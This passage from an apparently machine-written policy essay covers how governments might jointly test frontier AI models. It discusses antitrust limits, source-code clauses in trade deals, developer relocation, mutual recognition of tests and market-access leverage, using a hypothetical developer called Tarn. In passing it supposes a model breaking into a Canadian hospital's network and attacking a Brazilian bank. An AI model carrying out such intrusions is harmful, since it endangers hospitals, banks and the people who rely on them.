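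Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety conversations, and Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for one. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). Federal Trade Commission head Andrew Ferguson had already said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect established companies from new ones.

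American officials are more open to limited cooperation. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares it to a 2014 policy on sharing information about cyberattacks. Developers could probably exchange details of a newly found weakness or an attacker's methods, but not release dates or planned spending on training. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. However, guidance would not bind the courts or stop private lawsuits.

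European law poses a different risk. Carmakers worked together on cleaner exhaust systems, then agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about $1 billion for that agreement. AI developers that wrote a common safety standard would have to leave each company free to exceed it.

Felstead notes that a law requiring developers to stop at certain capability thresholds would largely remove the problem, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. This gives developers a reason to support joint oversight. A treaty that the United States put into its own law could slow all American developers at once and protect them from lawsuits by their customers. An order from a foreign inspectorate would probably protect them much less if no American law backed it.

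### Trade clauses on source code

Developers may also object that trade agreements protect their software from inspection. The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement, which took effect in 2020, bars each member country from demanding source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition for the sale or use of software from another member. Canada therefore can't require Tarn to hand over its code before selling a chatbot in Toronto.

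Under an exception in the agreement, regulators and courts can require a company to make source code available for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, provided they protect it from unauthorised disclosure. If Tarn's model broke into a Canadian hospital's network, a Canadian regulator could use this exception to ask for the code. A digital trade agreement between the United States and Japan has similar terms. The trade agreement between Britain and the EU has narrower exceptions, including one for regulators who protect people's safety online.

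Routine testing before release is the difficult case, because a government could call each test a specific examination, while Tarn could reply that a test every model must pass is a condition of sale. The clause also may not cover weights, since they are numbers produced by training rather than instructions written by a programmer.

Governments can avoid most of this dispute. Inspectors who test a model on Tarn's own computers may not need its source code. The states that set up a joint regime could also agree that its tests fall under the exception. The clauses would matter more if a few countries acted alone, because Tarn's home state could then challenge their demands as a breach of the trade agreement.

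### How far a developer could move

Tarn could threaten to leave a country that joined the regime. It could move its legal headquarters fairly easily, but moving the work would be harder. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) estimates that building a frontier developer outside the United States would cost about $500 billion over four years. More than half of that would pay for some 3 million advanced chips and the data centres to hold them, which would draw five to six gigawatts. Leicht warns that his computing figures could be far off, but they give an idea of what Tarn would have to replace.

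Tarn would start with a working model and experienced staff, which Leicht's project would lack. But its home state could forbid it from exporting the chips or the weights. The June order against Anthropic also treated access by foreign employees as an export, so a similar order could stop Tarn's engineers abroad from using its models. Many engineers might also refuse to move their families.

Existing contracts also make it harder for a developer to move. Anthropic's largest commitments are to Broadcom, Google, SpaceX and Amazon, all American companies that the US government can also regulate. Investors might object to a move too. At Anthropic they could do little to stop it, because the founders hold 50.1% of the votes through a single special share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO*.

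Gradual relocation is more plausible. About $825 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due after the first year, and a developer with that much left to spend could build its next sites where the rules are lightest. Governments that want data centres might then compete by offering lenient terms. Members of a joint regime could prevent this by applying the same duties to any developer that sells in their markets, wherever it trains its models.

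Leaving the United States would be hardest, because Washington controls the exports. American developers therefore have little power to escape a regime that their government supports, and no need to move if it opposes the regime.

### What governments could offer

Governments could make testing cheaper by accepting each other's results. Suppose Tarn earns as much as Anthropic, in five markets of equal size, and each market requires its own 30-day test. If Tarn has only one team that can support a test, it must take the tests one after another. Its customers wait 90 days on average, and the delay costs Tarn about $1.7 billion per model. A single test that all five markets accept would cut this to $550 million. Tarn would also need to disclose its secrets to only one testing team.

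Aviation regulators already work this way, and Amodei has cited the US Federal Aviation Administration as a model for regulating AI. Other countries give its approval of an aircraft considerable weight. But after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, China and the EU grounded the aircraft before the United States did, and European regulators later did their own review before letting it fly again. Countries would likewise stop accepting a joint AI approval if they thought the home state had been too lenient with its own company. The testing body would need staff from several member countries, and each member would need a way to suspend its recognition of an approval in an emergency.

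A joint regime could also protect developers from sudden orders by national governments, such as the one that took two of Anthropic's models off the market in June. Members could promise to give reasons, allow a quick appeal, and consult the joint testers before blocking a model that had passed their tests. This would do little for American developers unless the US government made the same promise. It would give up some freedom of action, but could keep an exception for emergencies, provided it justified each use within a few days.

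Relief from liability is a more doubtful offer. The United States has limited the liability of nuclear power companies since 1957 and requires them to carry insurance. A similar limit would make an AI developer's risks easier to insure, but it would leave some victims without full compensation and give the developer less reason to do more than the joint test required. Amodei has said that complying with AI legislation should not shield a company from liability, so at least one leading developer isn't asking for this. If governments did offer some relief, they could spare a company that passed the test from punitive damages but still make it pay for the harm it caused.

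Governments are also large customers, and could agree to buy only from developers that take part. The American government's FedRAMP programme does something similar for cloud services, letting many agencies rely on one security assessment. To make up for three reviews a year, member governments would have to buy about $1.7 billion more from Tarn than they otherwise would. This is a lot for a group of small countries but possible for the EU and Japan together. However, agencies could come to depend on Tarn and be reluctant to fail its next model.

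### Market access in exchange for testing

Governments that cannot persuade a developer's home state could use access to their own markets as leverage. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr that middle powers such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU members open their combined markets only to developers that accept testing before release and independent audits. These countries would also share testing facilities and report incidents to one another. LaForge and Orr want them to have a common plan ready for an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

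Complying with this proposal makes financial sense for a developer as long as it requires only testing. Reviews and evaluators would cost a developer of Anthropic's size about $1.9 billion a year, or just under 3% of its revenue, so complying would be the better choice if the pooled market provided clearly more than that. The pool would need to be much larger to make a developer give up a model. If the model would raise revenue by 10% everywhere, the pool would have to provide roughly a tenth of revenue before Tarn preferred to scrap the model.

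However, Tarn could lose less money by releasing the model in the United States immediately and submitting it for testing only in the pooled market. It would then lose a month of sales in those countries and none at home. People in Brazil would get a tested model, but the same model could still attack a Brazilian bank from a server in Virginia. To prevent this, members would have to require testing before the model is released anywhere in the world, which Tarn and its government would resist much more strongly.

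#### Would governments do without the best models?

Members could wait for a new model more easily than they could give up one they already use. If a new model is late, a law firm in Seoul keeps using last month's version and loses a few weeks of improvement. But a government that withdraws that version disrupts any work that depends on it. The threat is therefore most credible when it applies to new releases.

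Even a short wait for a model's review could be dangerous for security. If criminals elsewhere can use the model to find software flaws, hospitals and banks in the pooled market need it to find the same flaws first. Members could let trusted security teams use the model during the review.

Members would also be tempted to admit a model before other members had finished testing it. If India admitted a model while Brazil was still testing it, Indian software companies would gain an advantage, and Brazilian companies would demand access too. A law that automatically barred untested models would be harder to abandon than a decision that each minister could change under pressure.

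#### Would the home state retaliate?

Washington has already threatened tariffs over European technology fines, and it could divide a pooled market by making separate offers to its members. Leicht expects it to use this tactic against any coalition that tried to build its own frontier AI, perhaps by offering a close ally new data centres and an exemption from export controls. He doubts that Japan and South Korea would reliably join such a coalition, because they depend on American security guarantees. LaForge and Orr count on both countries, though for a less provocative plan.

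The United States could also retaliate by withholding its models from countries that demanded tests. The June order showed that it can cut off every foreign user within days. But American developers would then lose foreign customers. A company that has promised to spend $895 billion needs those customers, and would have good reason to tell the White House that losing them would cost more than a month of testing.

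Retaliation therefore seems less likely against a modest testing rule than against a power to stop training. Members could lower the risk further by accepting tests that American or British institutes have already run to an agreed standard, as long as members could see the full results and repeat a sample of the tests. Tarn would then face few extra delays, and Washington would find it harder to call the rule an attack on American companies. Members would still need American permission to see the models early, so the rule would need to set a date after which they could run their own tests and keep an untested model off their markets.
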